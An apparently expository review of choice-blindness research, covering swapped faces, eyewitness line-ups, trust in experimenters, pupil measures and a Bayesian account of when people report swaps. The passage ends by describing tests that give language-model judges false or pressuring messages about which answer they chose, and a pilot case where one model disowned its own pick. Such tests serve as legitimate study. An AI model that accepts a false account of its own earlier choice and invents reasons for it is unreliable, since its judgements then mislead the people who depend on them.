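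**Emotional expression** clearly affected how often students detected swaps in one experiment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues showed 60 students both pairs of sad faces and pairs of neutral ones, with three swaps of each kind. The students detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces but only 17.8% between sad ones. The sad and neutral pairs were about equally similar, and the order of the two blocks did not explain the difference. With another 60 students, the detection rates for neutral faces (31.7%) and happy faces (27.2%) did not differ significantly.

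Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that sad faces receive less attention because people find them less attractive. Raters gave sad faces an average of 2.3 out of 9 for attractiveness, compared with 4.3 for neutral faces, and students mentioned fewer facial features when explaining choices between sad faces. Students whose descriptions became sparser for sad faces also tended to lose more of their ability to detect swaps. Alternatively, students may have had weaker preferences between two faces they did not find attractive, so receiving the wrong one bothered them less.

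### When almost everyone notices

Choice blindness is much less common when people have strong preferences about the options. Somerville and McGowan showed this with chocolate in *Can chocolate cure blindness?* (2016).

Choice blindness can also nearly disappear when people have a clear memory to check. In the immediate eyewitness tests, a photograph appeared within half a second of the participant's choice. About a third of participants didn't mention a swap at the time, but 56 of the 57 had reported noticing one by the end of the questionnaire. In the first experiment in the series, participants chose the most sympathetic person in the film, and 73.5% reported the swap immediately. Only 3 of the 34 had picked the criminal, so most could probably remember choosing "the victim" or "a bystander" even if they remembered the face less clearly.

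A delay of two days brought choice blindness back. Better memory again helped witnesses notice the swaps. Those who caught the first swap at the time had all identified the culprits correctly in the line-ups the experimenters later altered, while those who missed it had been right 84% of the time. Most of the witnesses who missed the swap had therefore remembered the culprit well two days earlier. They may have forgotten since then, or may never have compared the photograph with their memory.

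Choice blindness can also affect people's memories of their own lives. In a related study, researchers altered participants' admissions of past rule-breaking, and some participants accepted the altered versions. According to Sagana and colleagues, the study also indicated that people are more likely to miss a change as their memory of their answers fades.

### Do accepted swaps change later preferences?

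In the Singapore experiment, participants rated the attractiveness of each face separately about six minutes after choosing. Taya and colleagues measured how much higher each person rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of that person's ratings. The gap averaged 0.68 for choices participants had not explained, 0.91 for real choices they had explained, and 0.38 for swapped choices they had explained. People still preferred their original choice on average, but explaining a choice pushed their ratings towards the face they were explaining.

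The effect did not last: when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were practically equal, at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55. The first result is still useful because the experiment avoided a weakness in earlier studies by Johansson's group, which had asked people to rate the supposedly chosen face immediately and always before the other one. Taya and colleagues mixed all the faces together, so participants could not tell from the order which one they were supposed to prefer.

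A real choice can also strengthen a preference. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) is a meta-analysis of experiments on this effect, limited to designs that avoid a known statistical problem, in which a choice only reveals a preference that earlier ratings measured imprecisely. These experiments do not swap participants' choices, so they cannot show whether a false belief about one's choice has the same effect.

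Results conflicted most on political attitudes. At the end of the Swedish study, 48% of participants were willing to consider switching between the left- and right-wing coalitions. In Buenos Aires, no interviewee who had named a candidate changed their voting intention. Online, 5% of participants with altered answers changed theirs, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, but the difference was not significant.

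Participants in Argentina detected a larger share of the changes than those in Sweden, and the Argentine election was highly polarised. The outcomes also differ, because being willing to consider another party is a much smaller change than deciding to vote for it. Some Argentine participants dismissed the questions as irrelevant to their politics, while others strongly disliked the other party. Rieznik and colleagues argue that people can accept several altered opinions without this affecting their vote, and their results support that.

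A smaller change of opinion may last longer. Vogel and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Strandberg and colleagues in which altering participants' answers shifted their political attitudes for at least a week. By contrast, when Sagana and colleagues repeated two of their eyewitness tests a day later, only two participants changed an identification, and neither picked the face that had been swapped in.

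Three to five months after the 48-hour experiment, 14 witnesses looked at the line-ups again. They chose the swapped-in person in only 1 of 28 altered line-ups. But their accuracy on these line-ups had fallen from 89% to 39%, compared with a fall from 89% to 82% on the unaltered ones. Most of the 14 had noticed a swap, so the swaps may have damaged their memory even though they did not accept them, but the group is too small to be sure.

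### Rejecting the face one wanted

Vogel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who reject an outcome do so because it differs from what they wanted. Eighty participants saw pairs of faces for three seconds. Playing cards then covered the faces, and participants quickly moved a mouse cursor to the card hiding the face they preferred. The selected face reappeared for six seconds. Participants then either chose a reason from a list or pressed a button to report that they preferred the other face.

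On some trials, the computer secretly swapped the faces while they were covered. On others, it predicted where the cursor was heading and diverted it to the opposite card. When it did both, the cursor reached the wrong card, but the face underneath was the one the participant wanted.

| What the computer changed | Face shown | Participants who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The one they wanted | 1.6% |
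| The faces | The one they did not want | 23% |
| The cursor's path | The one they did not want | 73% |
| The faces and the cursor's path | The one they wanted | 59% |

Participants were far more likely to object to the unwanted face when the cursor had gone astray than when the computer had only swapped the faces. They also rejected the face they wanted more often than they rejected an ordinary swap. They may have used a simple rule, such as assuming that a face could not be their choice if the cursor had gone to the wrong place. Vogel and colleagues consider this plausible, but their additional analyses did not settle the question.

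The mistaken rejections also seem to have affected later choices. When participants saw the same pairs again, they were about 2.6 times less likely to choose the face they had originally preferred if they had mistakenly rejected it, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.1 to 6.1. The corresponding effect for ordinary swaps was not significant.

These participants were right that something had gone wrong but misidentified the face they had wanted. People who object on a swap trial may therefore be reacting to a clue about how the outcome was produced, without comparing the outcome with their original choice.

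## How trust in the experimenter changes detection

If a stray cursor can make people reject the face they wanted, a careless experimenter might make them reject a swapped one. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. They suspected that participants trust a laboratory not to make mistakes, and would object to swaps more often if something shook that trust.

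All three of their experiments used a computer version of the 2005 face task, again with 15 pairs and swaps in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. After each choice, participants rated their confidence and then saw the outcome above a set of buttons. Six gave possible reasons, such as the eyes or the nose, and in the first two experiments a seventh read "I chose the other card".

### A clumsy helper and a bad reputation

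The first experiment had 77 students. After the eighth pair, 53 of them saw a fake Windows error message and went to find help, while the other 24 saw no error. An actor posing as a researcher spent three minutes on the problem. With 26 students he acted self-assured, and with 27 he said he didn't really have the skills to fix it. Only 11% of the students who had met the competent helper detected the next swap, compared with 44% of those who had met the incompetent one.

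In the second experiment, with 41 students, nothing went wrong with the computer. The same actor posed as another participant and chatted with each student in the waiting room, giving either a good or a bad impression of the laboratory and its researchers. None of the 21 students given a good impression detected the first swap, compared with 5 of the 20 given a bad one.

| Experiment | Impression of the researchers | First swap | Second swap | Third swap | False alarms |
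|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competent | 15% (before the error) | 11% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1 | Incompetent | 11% (before the error) | 44% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 1 | No error or helper | 13% | 13% | 29% | 3.1% |
| 2 | Competent | 0% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | Incompetent | 25% | 20% | 15% | 2.9% |

The error message alone does not explain the result, because students who met the competent helper detected no more swaps than those who saw no error. The helper's behaviour also did not affect students' confidence in their choices, so it probably did not change how strongly they preferred one face.

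The effect faded quickly in both experiments. Marchant and colleagues suggest that participants gradually replace a first impression with their own experience of the task, and that some who thought the researchers incompetent may have lost interest. But these groups are so small that a few people can change the percentages considerably.

The third experiment was much larger, with 442 people online, and used a milder cue. A welcome message described the researchers' status and experience in a way that made them seem either more or less competent. The button now read "I actually prefer the other face", which is less suggestive of a swap. People who read the unflattering message detected the first swap more often than those who read the flattering one, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the second or third.

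The evidence for that first difference is fairly weak. Marchant and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.037. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A regression covering all three swaps found a significant effect of the message, so the result is not a complete failure to replicate. But reading a sentence or two about the researchers clearly has less influence than meeting a researcher who can't fix the computer.

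### More hits and more false alarms

Distrustful participants also raised more false alarms in the second and third experiments. In the third, false alarms rose from 2.4% to 3.9%. Marchant and colleagues conclude that these participants needed less evidence before reporting a swap.

The figures for the second experiment fit this explanation. With all three swaps combined, students with a good impression of the laboratory detected 5 of 63 and raised about one false alarm in 252 control trials. Those with a bad impression detected 12 of 60 and raised about seven false alarms in 240. d′ is therefore roughly 1.2 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. The distrustful students reported more swaps but were no better at telling swaps from control trials. However, the first group's d′ is very imprecise because it depends on a single false alarm.

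In the first experiment, by contrast, students detected the next swap after the computer error four times as often with the incompetent helper as with the competent one, while false alarms were rare with both (2.2% and 1.5%). Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9 with the incompetent helper and 1.0 with the competent one. If students had only become more willing to object, the false alarm rate with the incompetent helper should have risen to about 14%.

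Students who met the incompetent helper may therefore have looked at the pictures more carefully. Alternatively, the right face may hardly ever look wrong, so people can lower their standard of evidence without raising many false alarms. In that case, the two bell curves of equal width that d′ assumes describe the task poorly.

### How much evidence justifies an objection

Marchant and colleagues propose that a swap produces a noisy error signal, and that people report the swap only if this signal passes a threshold. The signal might be a vague sense that the face is unfamiliar, or a clear memory of choosing someone else. The threshold depends on how likely people think a swap is and on what they stand to lose by objecting. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) sketch a similar Bayesian model, in which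 people accept a swap when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the signs of a mismatch.

One can write this as a rule. Let p be the probability that a person gives to a swap before seeing the outcome, C the cost of objecting to the right face, and M the cost of letting a swap pass. The person should report a swap when

P(signal | swap) / P(signal | no swap) > [(1 − p) / p] × [C / M]

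The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the signal is after a swap than without one. The right side is the threshold, which rises when swaps seem less likely or when a mistaken objection would have worse consequences.

Suppose that missing a swap is as bad as objecting when there was none. Someone who thinks that 1% of outcomes are wrong should then object only if the evidence is at least 99 times as likely after a swap as without one. For someone who expects 20% to be wrong, 4 times is enough. If both get a signal that is 20 times as likely after a swap, the trusting person's probability of a swap rises from 1% to about 17%, so it is still sensible to assume that the face is right. The suspicious person's probability rises from 20% to about 83%, so it makes sense to object.

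This can produce very different detection rates in people who perceive the swaps equally well. With a d′ of 2, a person with the 1% prior would report about 10% of swaps and almost never raise a false alarm. With the 20% prior, the same person would report 62% of swaps and raise false alarms on 4.5% of control trials. These numbers are illustrative, since the experiments didn't measure participants' priors. A low detection rate can therefore come from strong trust as well as from poor memory of the choice.

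The rule also assumes that a correct objection has no downside. If it embarrasses the experimenter, one should subtract that embarrassment from M, the harm of a missed swap. When the embarrassment outweighs that harm, the person will not speak, however strong the evidence is.

Grassi and colleagues also separate detecting a swap from deciding whether to report it. In a brain-scanning experiment with 57 people, Vogel found that detected swaps came with activity in regions associated with monitoring rewards and in regions associated with reasoning. This is compatible with people receiving a signal and then interpreting it, but the support is weak because these regions are active in many other tasks.

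### Telling people to look for swaps

The most direct way to change the prior is to tell people about the swaps. In an online experiment on faces, Vogel and colleagues warned half of the 200 participants that the computer would sometimes show the wrong face and asked them to try to catch it. Each participant had eight swaps and could press a button to say that they preferred the other face. According to Vogel's thesis, the warned group detected 76% of the swaps, compared with 42% for the other group.

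Even the participants who were looking for swaps accepted nearly a quarter of them. They had no reason to hide their doubts, because their task was to object. When they missed a swap, they were more likely to choose the swapped-in face later. Politeness therefore can't easily explain these misses, which suggest that the signal of a swap is sometimes too weak to notice even for someone expecting it.

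Besides changing people's trust in the experimenter, the instructions gave them a reason to study and remember the faces, so the increase in detection from 42% to 76% does not measure the effect of trust alone. False alarm rates, or how often people reported a swap when there was none, would help to separate these effects. If the uninformed group had a false alarm rate of 2% and the informed group was only more willing to object, the informed group's rate would be about 13%. A smaller increase would suggest that the informed group was also better at telling swapped faces from unswapped ones. Researchers who warn a language model that someone may have edited its replies also need to compare its false alarm rates with and without the warning.

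The uninformed group provides another test of the account. The more ordinary trials participants had completed before their first swap, the less likely they were to detect it. This is what one would expect if each correct outcome strengthened their trust. (They may also have become tired or bored, which would have the same effect.)

Trust can also weaken. If people feel that something is wrong with one outcome but let it pass, they may be more suspicious of the next. That would help explain why detection often increases over successive swaps, and rose from 0% to 14.3% among the students who had heard good things about the laboratory.

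Such explanations are fairly easy to produce, however, because almost any detection rate will fit the rule if one can choose the prior and the strength of the signal afterwards. Testing the rule requires changing one of them while measuring the other. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection was 80% with a special interview about the choice and 33% without it. The interview may have strengthened the signal by helping people recall their choice, but it may also have made them more willing to question the outcome.

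### Expecting a swap and being willing to mention it

Marchant and colleagues suspect that their cues mainly changed how likely participants thought a mistake was, but they cannot rule out a change in the penalty participants expected for a mistaken objection. Detection rates alone cannot separate these effects, because the rule multiplies likelihood and penalty. Raising the prior probability of a mistake from 1% to 20% lowers the threshold as much as dividing the penalty by about 25.

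Some evidence suggests that participants miss swaps because they don't expect them, rather than noticing them and staying silent out of embarrassment. In the third experiment, participants read a message at home and pressed a button, so there was nobody in the room to embarrass. Vogel's review of the literature also finds no link between choice blindness and either compliance or the wish to make a good impression. If embarrassment were a major cause, people who score high on these traits should report fewer swaps.

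People should also detect more swaps when missing one has worse consequences. Yet Vogel notes that people continued to miss swaps even when they were going to receive the jam, tea or chocolate they had chosen. This doesn't fit the rule very well, though getting the wrong jam may be too small a loss to matter. A better experiment would be to ask participants beforehand how often they expect errors, then vary the payment for correct objections and the penalty for false alarms.

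### Warning eyewitnesses

The results of *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* seem to conflict with the account. The 2018 study largely repeated the earlier eyewitness experiment with a 48-hour delay, again with two swaps per person. Its 119 participants were asked to explain their decisions as if to a judge.

Before giving their explanations, one group read a warning that "procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures!" A second read the same warning only afterwards. A third read a longer warning afterwards, which described how an error could put the wrong person on trial and urged them to rely on their own memory. A fourth received no warning. All four groups then completed a questionnaire about the swaps.

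Warnings did not significantly raise detection above that of the unwarned group. But when participants explained their decisions, only the group warned earliest had read anything about errors. The published odds ratios imply that this group reported about 31% of swaps at that point, while the other three reported between 14% and 19%. Its rate was significantly higher than that of each group warned later, but not significantly higher than that of the group given no warning. Since all three were still unwarned, the early warning probably did help people speak up sooner.

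The advantage had disappeared by the end of the questionnaire, which had told everyone that some participants had seen the wrong faces. The researchers acknowledge that this was a stronger and more specific warning than the ones they were testing. A general remark about procedural errors may also change people's expectations very little. If it raised a witness's prior probability of an error from 1% to 3%, the witness would still need evidence favoring an error by about 32 to 1 to consider one as likely as not.

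The longer warning is harder to reconcile with the account. It should have made a swap seem more plausible, but people who read it detected fewer swaps overall than those who read the short warning afterwards, roughly 50% against 68%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They took the general failure of the warnings as evidence that choice blindness is not a social effect. But people barely acted on the warnings, so this result cannot show that trust is unimportant.

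Witnesses' confidence ratings suggest that they registered more than they reported. Average confidence fell from 69% before the outcome to 44% after it on swapped line-ups, but only from 71% to 66% on untouched ones. Even if confidence had dropped to zero for the 19% of swaps that witnesses reported at the time, this would not explain the whole difference, so it must also have fallen more than usual after some unreported swaps.

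Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a brain–computer interface, which reads signals from a person's brain as they decide. During choice blindness, people still monitored the internal evidence behind their decision, but the misleading outcome influenced them more.

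## The pupil study: noticing a swap without reporting it

Falling confidence is only an indirect sign that the eyewitnesses noticed swaps without reporting them at the time. Grassi and colleagues call this covert detection and looked for more direct evidence of it. In two experiments, they measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and gave an unannounced memory test at the end. They concluded that people often notice swaps but hesitate to mention them, and that earlier studies had overestimated choice blindness.

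### Two experiments and a memory test

In the first experiment, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and picked the one from each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. In the second, 23 people picked the more attractive of two women's faces, shown in black and white. In both experiments, each person judged 30 pairs on a computer in a laboratory.

On 16 of the 30 trials, participants rated the picture they had just chosen and their confidence in the choice. After a 2.5-second pause, a picture appeared for five seconds while an eye tracker measured one pupil. Participants then explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of these 16 trials, the computer showed the picture they had rejected.

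Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as reported if the participant clearly indicated that something was wrong, or gave reasons that plainly referred to the original picture. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, then told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs in a new order. Participants marked the pairs they thought the computer had swapped.

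| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swap trials | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 185 (56.4%) | 110 (59.8%) |
| Identified on the sheet | 277 (84.5%) | 80 (43.5%) |
| Clearly unreported at the time | 138 | 68 |
| Unreported but identified on the sheet | 115 (83%) | 20 (29%) |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly marked | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Adding the two experiments together gives 135 swaps that people did not report but later identified, out of 206 unreported swaps. This is the basis of the paper's estimate that 65.5% of unreported swaps were covert detections. (The paper gives the number of unreported swaps in the photograph experiment as 135 in one place and 138 in another. The second figure is almost certainly right, because it is what remains of the 328 swaps after subtracting the 185 reported ones and 5 ambiguous remarks.)

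The experiments behind the combined estimate differ greatly. The photographs account for 115 of the 135 supposed covert detections. The figure for faces is only 29%, and most of the laboratory studies that made choice blindness famous used faces. The paper also states that up to 80% of participants detected swaps covertly, but this figure counts everyone in the photograph experiment who left at least one swap unreported.

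### Why people kept quiet

After revealing the swaps, Grassi and colleagues asked participants why they had not mentioned them, offering a list of possible reasons and allowing more than one answer. Nine of the ten people who never reported a swap in the photograph experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of 13 people who reported only some of the swaps, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and 7 said they had suspected an error in the experiment. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps, then gave reasons for choosing the pictures anyway.

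Other participants seem not to have cared much which picture they got. One called the choice "a 50:50 decision" while explaining a swapped picture, and later identified the swap correctly. In both experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been more confident in their choice. A chance to win a €50 voucher made no significant difference, but participants without it were already highly motivated.

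These explanations fit a computer task better than a card trick. People often press the wrong key, but someone who has just pointed at a photograph can't explain the swap that way. Grassi and colleagues accept that people would have different reasons for staying silent with real cards, but they see no reason why covert detection should not happen there too. They suggest that a convincing trick may persuade people that they have misremembered their choice. Those people would then hold a false belief about what they chose, which is much closer to the original account of choice blindness than to covert detection.

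In the interview after the 2005 card experiment, participants identified at most 15% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, about half the share in the newer face experiment. But only people who said they had noticed something went through the pictures in the 2005 interview, so it could have missed some swaps that participants had noticed.

Open questions at the end of a session fail to identify many participants who noticed a swap. In the newer face experiment, 22 of the 23 participants had reported at least one swap aloud, but when the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, only 11 of the 20 who answered mentioned the swaps. A participant who doesn't mention swaps in an interview may therefore still have noticed them.

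### Noticing at the time or working it out later

A participant could mark the right pair on the sheet without having noticed the swap when it happened, because the sheet shows both pictures in each pair and by then she knows about the swaps. Suppose she remembers praising a photograph of a harbour but now sees that she much prefers the forest next to it. She can work out that the computer swapped them, even if she suspected nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have influenced the answers.

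In the photograph experiment, there is good evidence that it was not the full explanation. Before learning about the swaps, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures when the experimenter asked if they had noticed anything special. Only four people answered without mentioning them, and three of those four had reported swaps earlier. Most participants had therefore noticed some swaps, but they may not have noticed every swap they later marked.

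The number of swaps also matters. Half of the choices participants explained were swapped, so by the fifth or sixth wrong picture they could reasonably assume that wrong pictures were part of the task. In the 2005 study the proportion was the same, but there were only three swaps. Someone who says nothing about a seventh wrong picture may still be fooled by a single one.

The first swap is therefore the most informative. In the photograph experiment, 10 of the 41 participants reported it at once and 31 identified it on the sheet, so at least 21 identified it without having reported it. Covert detection may have been common from the start, but these people saw up to seven more swaps before filling in the sheet, and a later one could have made them reinterpret a moment of doubt about the first.

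With faces, guessing is a bigger problem. Participants wrongly marked 44 pairs, or 8.7% of all the unswapped pairs. But they may have concentrated on the pictures they remembered explaining. If all 44 mistakes were among those pictures, they wrongly marked 24% of the unswapped pairs they had explained, not far below the 29% of unreported swaps they marked correctly.

On the other hand, the sheet also misses swaps that people did notice. Participants marked only 52.7% of the swaps between faces that they had themselves reported aloud. Both errors can be corrected roughly by assuming that people who noticed a swap silently would remember it as often as those who spoke up, and that everyone else was guessing. If s is the share of unreported swaps that people noticed and g is the share of pairs they would mark by guessing, then

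0.294 = 0.527s + g(1 − s)

If g is 8.7%, s is 47%, but if g is 24%, s is only 19%. The true share could be higher if saying something aloud makes a swap easier to remember, because people who noticed but stayed silent would then have forgotten more often. For faces, then, the data are compatible with anything from a fairly small minority of swaps being noticed silently to about half or more. The same calculation gives about 96% for the photographs, but it corrects only for guessing and forgetting, not for people who worked out the answer from the sheet.

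### What the pupils showed

Measuring pupil size avoids the problems of memory because the eye tracker recorded it before participants gave their explanations. Grassi and colleagues had usable recordings from 35 people in the photograph experiment and 21 in the face experiment. They expected pupils to widen whenever someone noticed a swap, whether or not the person reported it. They expected pupils to respond as they did on an ordinary trial if the person neither reported the swap nor identified it later.

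Pupils did widen more on swap trials than on control trials in both experiments. The table shows the average difference in standardised units:

| Type of swap | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at once | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Identified only afterwards | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Neither reported nor identified | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The result for photographs that people neither reported nor identified comes from only 16 trials with 11 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.61, so it is compatible with no effect or with an effect as large as the one for reported swaps.

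In the face experiment, pupils widened about as much for these apparently unnoticed swaps as for reported ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Perhaps participants noticed the swaps and then forgot which faces were involved. But if pupils can also widen when a person notices nothing, a wide pupil is not good evidence of covert detection. After a swap, participants see a picture they had turned down, and their pupils might react to a less appealing picture even if they have forgotten their choice.

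Grassi and colleagues also tried to classify single trials by pupil size. They told swap trials from control trials in 345 of 527 cases with photographs and 175 of 288 with faces, somewhat better than chance. But they could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones, with success rates of 51.4% for photographs and 45.9% for faces.

They take this as a sign that people noticed both kinds of swap and that something else determined whether they reported them. This is possible, but failing to find a difference in such noisy data is weak evidence that none exists. The result also doesn't show what the pupils were responding to. If wider pupils meant a clearer sense that something was wrong, then under the threshold account of reporting, pupils would be wider on reported swaps.

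### Effort without awareness

An earlier and larger study did find that difference. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) summarises the paper, in which 76 people chose between faces on a computer, with eight swaps in 36 trials. They could respond to each outcome by naming the facial feature that had mattered most or by saying that they preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they detected a swap, their pupils were wider, they responded faster and they looked less at the face than when they didn't detect one.

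Pärnamets argued that these differences help rule out the idea that participants were just going along with what the experimenter seemed to want. If they had noticed every swap and chosen which ones to mention, we might expect their eyes to behave in much the same way each time.

According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 version of the study also found that people's pupils were wider when they missed a swap than on ordinary trials. Its authors suggested that the wider pupils reflected extra mental effort by people unaware of the swap. The brain might register a conflict between the face and the original choice, and work harder to produce a reason, without the person realising that the face was wrong.

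Grassi and colleagues reply that the swaps counted as undetected in that study probably included some that participants noticed but didn't report and others that they missed. The study had no memory test to separate the two. Participants also took longer to respond to these swaps than to ordinary outcomes, which may be another sign that they were partly aware of them.

Average pupil responses cannot distinguish between these accounts. Suppose that pupils widen, on average, half as much on undetected swaps as on detected ones. This could happen because people fully noticed half of the undetected swaps and missed the rest, or because every undetected swap produced a weak response that nobody was aware of.

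One result does favour covert detection. In the face experiment by Grassi and colleagues, pupils were significantly wider for unreported swaps that people later identified than for those they did not identify. The difference for the photographs was in the same direction but was not significant. But a conflict that people were unaware of could also make a picture more memorable, and so easier to identify later.

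Unreported noticing also makes brain scans harder to interpret. Vogel scanned people as they silently explained their choices, and compared undetected swaps with ordinary choices. The swaps produced more activity in regions that people use to understand others and in regions associated with checking whether a memory is real. Vogel suggests that people were working to reconcile an accurate memory of their choice with a false belief about it. But people who noticed the swap, didn't report it, and deliberately invented a reason could have shown the same pattern.

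A better test would record pupils while people are looking for swaps and have an easy way to report them, as in the online experiment that warned people beforehand. If pupils widened on swaps that even these people missed, that would be strong evidence that dilation can occur without awareness. If they didn't, there would be a stronger case that people in the other experiments noticed swaps without reporting them. Measuring a language model's internals raises a similar question, since a trace of a swap inside the model need not affect what it reports.

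### A guided interview before the explanation

People can also fail to notice a swap because they never consult a memory they still have. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card experiment with 30 students, using the faces from Johansson and colleagues' 2006 study. They planned three swaps for each student. In two, the interviewer handed over the card and asked for reasons as usual. In the other, the interviewer returned the card face down and first spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choosing.

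The interviewer asked students to picture the two faces again and to describe what they had looked at, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why they had chosen a face, because Petitmengin and colleagues believed that this question leads people to produce justifications instead of memories. Only then did the student turn over the card. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without them. (The paper's counts vary slightly, and elsewhere it mentions 24 and 46 reports.)

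This result is striking because a half-hour delay should make a face harder to remember. The students could not have studied the faces harder in anticipation, since they didn't know which choices would lead to an interview. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people in an ordinary trial still have the memory but don't recall it.

But these percentages include swaps that students identified only at the end of the session. Students detected 8 of 25 swaps (32%) immediately after the guided interview and 5 of 48 (10%) without it. The later identifications are less convincing because the long interview made one picture stand out. When the experimenter explained the trick and asked which pictures might have been swapped, a student who was only guessing might well have named the one with all the questions.

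The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this could not have done much harm, because the interviewer avoided suggesting anything about the faces and they could check this in the recordings. Their argument covers verbal hints but not tone or expression. The immediate detections still suggest that recalling the choice helps, though the effect may be smaller than the difference between 80% and 33%.

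The guided interviews produced much longer accounts, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208. Students described zooming in on a mouth, laying one face over the other like a tracing, or imagining how the woman would react if they said hello. Petitmengin and colleagues regard these descriptions as reliable because the students remembered their choices well enough to catch the swaps. But a person could correctly remember which face they chose and still make up an account of how they chose it. The researchers suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which could at least confirm where people had looked.

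### Misremembering a choice or making a new one

Philosophers distinguish two mistakes that someone who really has missed a swap may have made. In a choice error, the person still prefers the original picture but wrongly believes that they chose the other one. In a choice change, being told that they chose the other picture leads them to prefer it, so they are right about what they prefer now but don't realise that they preferred something else a few seconds ago.

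People who accept a swapped face are more likely to choose it again later, which offers some support for choice change. But the new preference may have formed while they were explaining the choice, after they had already mistaken the swapped face for the one they chose. In the Singapore experiment, people who had explained a swapped choice still rated their original face higher on average, so any change was often incomplete.

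Grassi and colleagues propose a more deliberate kind of change, in which people notice the swap, find the other picture acceptable and go along with it. This is plausible when people have almost no preference between the options, but less so when someone had a strong preference and ends up defending the opposite one.

Each of these readings has different implications for the reasons people gave:

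| What happened | What the explanation may tell us |
|---|---|
| The person misremembered the choice | Reasons based on the wrong picture are confabulated, but others may still come from the original choice |
| The person unknowingly formed a new preference | The reasons may be true of the new preference, but those that arose after the swap cannot explain the original choice |
| The person noticed and changed their mind | The reasons may be sincere, but they answer a question about the new choice |
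| The person noticed and played along | The reasons are made up knowingly, so they are not confabulation |

Of the ten people who never reported a swap in the photograph experiment, eight said they had played along and come up with reasons for the picture on the screen. If many participants in earlier experiments did the same, the similarity between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices would be much weaker evidence for the radical reading. It would show that people can invent a convincing reason on request, not that they normally do so without realising it.

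But covert detection shows only that people know which picture they chose. They may still be wrong about why they chose it, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. Grassi and colleagues did not know what had caused any of the choices, so they could not check whether the reasons people gave for their real choices were more accurate than the ones they made up.

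## Telling model judges that they chose the other answer

Developers often train chat assistants on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and some use language models as judges instead. Wu gave both kinds of judge false information about their choices, using answer pairs from the same public dataset. When explaining their choice, the people could no longer see the answer they had chosen, but the models still had their choice in the transcript. This made the models' task much easier, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

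### Annotators who explained the wrong answer

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and had to justify ten of their choices in writing. After a pause of 0.8 seconds, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In four of the ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or whether this one had been A or B.

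Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Of the 50 participants, 11 objected at least once, and nine others described the manipulation in a questionnaire after the task, so 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

Many of the choices may have been close to arbitrary. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some pairs were probably too similar in quality to rank reliably, and some participants may have read them carelessly. Either would make a swap easier to miss.

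Wu then had several language models judge which answer each justification was about:

| What the justification refers to | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the participant chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only this answer contains |
| The answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only this answer contains |
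| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Among the reasons that fit only one answer, more were about the original answer than about the replacement. The pension study found a similar pattern, while the 2005 face experiment found a nearly even split. Wu regards the reasons about the original answer as a sign of implicit detection. A simpler explanation is that participants remembered their choice without detecting the replacement. They soon learned that they had to justify about half of their choices, so they may have had a reason ready and typed it without reading the page.

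The difference between 69 and 42 may also be too large. In a second round of checks, other models re-examined the justifications assigned to the answer on the page and reclassified 13 of them, but did not re-examine those assigned to the original answer.

### Three replies to a model's choice

For the second experiment, Wu tested 15 models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Command-A, two Gemini Flash models (2.0 and 2.5), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, three Llama models, two Mistral models and three Qwen models. Each model read 200 pairs of answers, picked the better answer in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then continued the conversation in one of three ways:

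- **Misattribution:** The next message was calm but false, such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B. It then asked what made A stronger.
- **Pressure:** The user didn't misstate the model's choice, but called the other answer much better and urged the model to reconsider.
- **Control:** The message had the same wording as in the misattribution condition but named the answer the model had really chosen.

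The exchange in which DeepSeek-V3 picked one answer and then dismissed it as "an unnecessary and confusing tangent" comes from a pilot study. This seems to have been a rare lapse, because the model detected 99 of the pilot's 100 misattributions.

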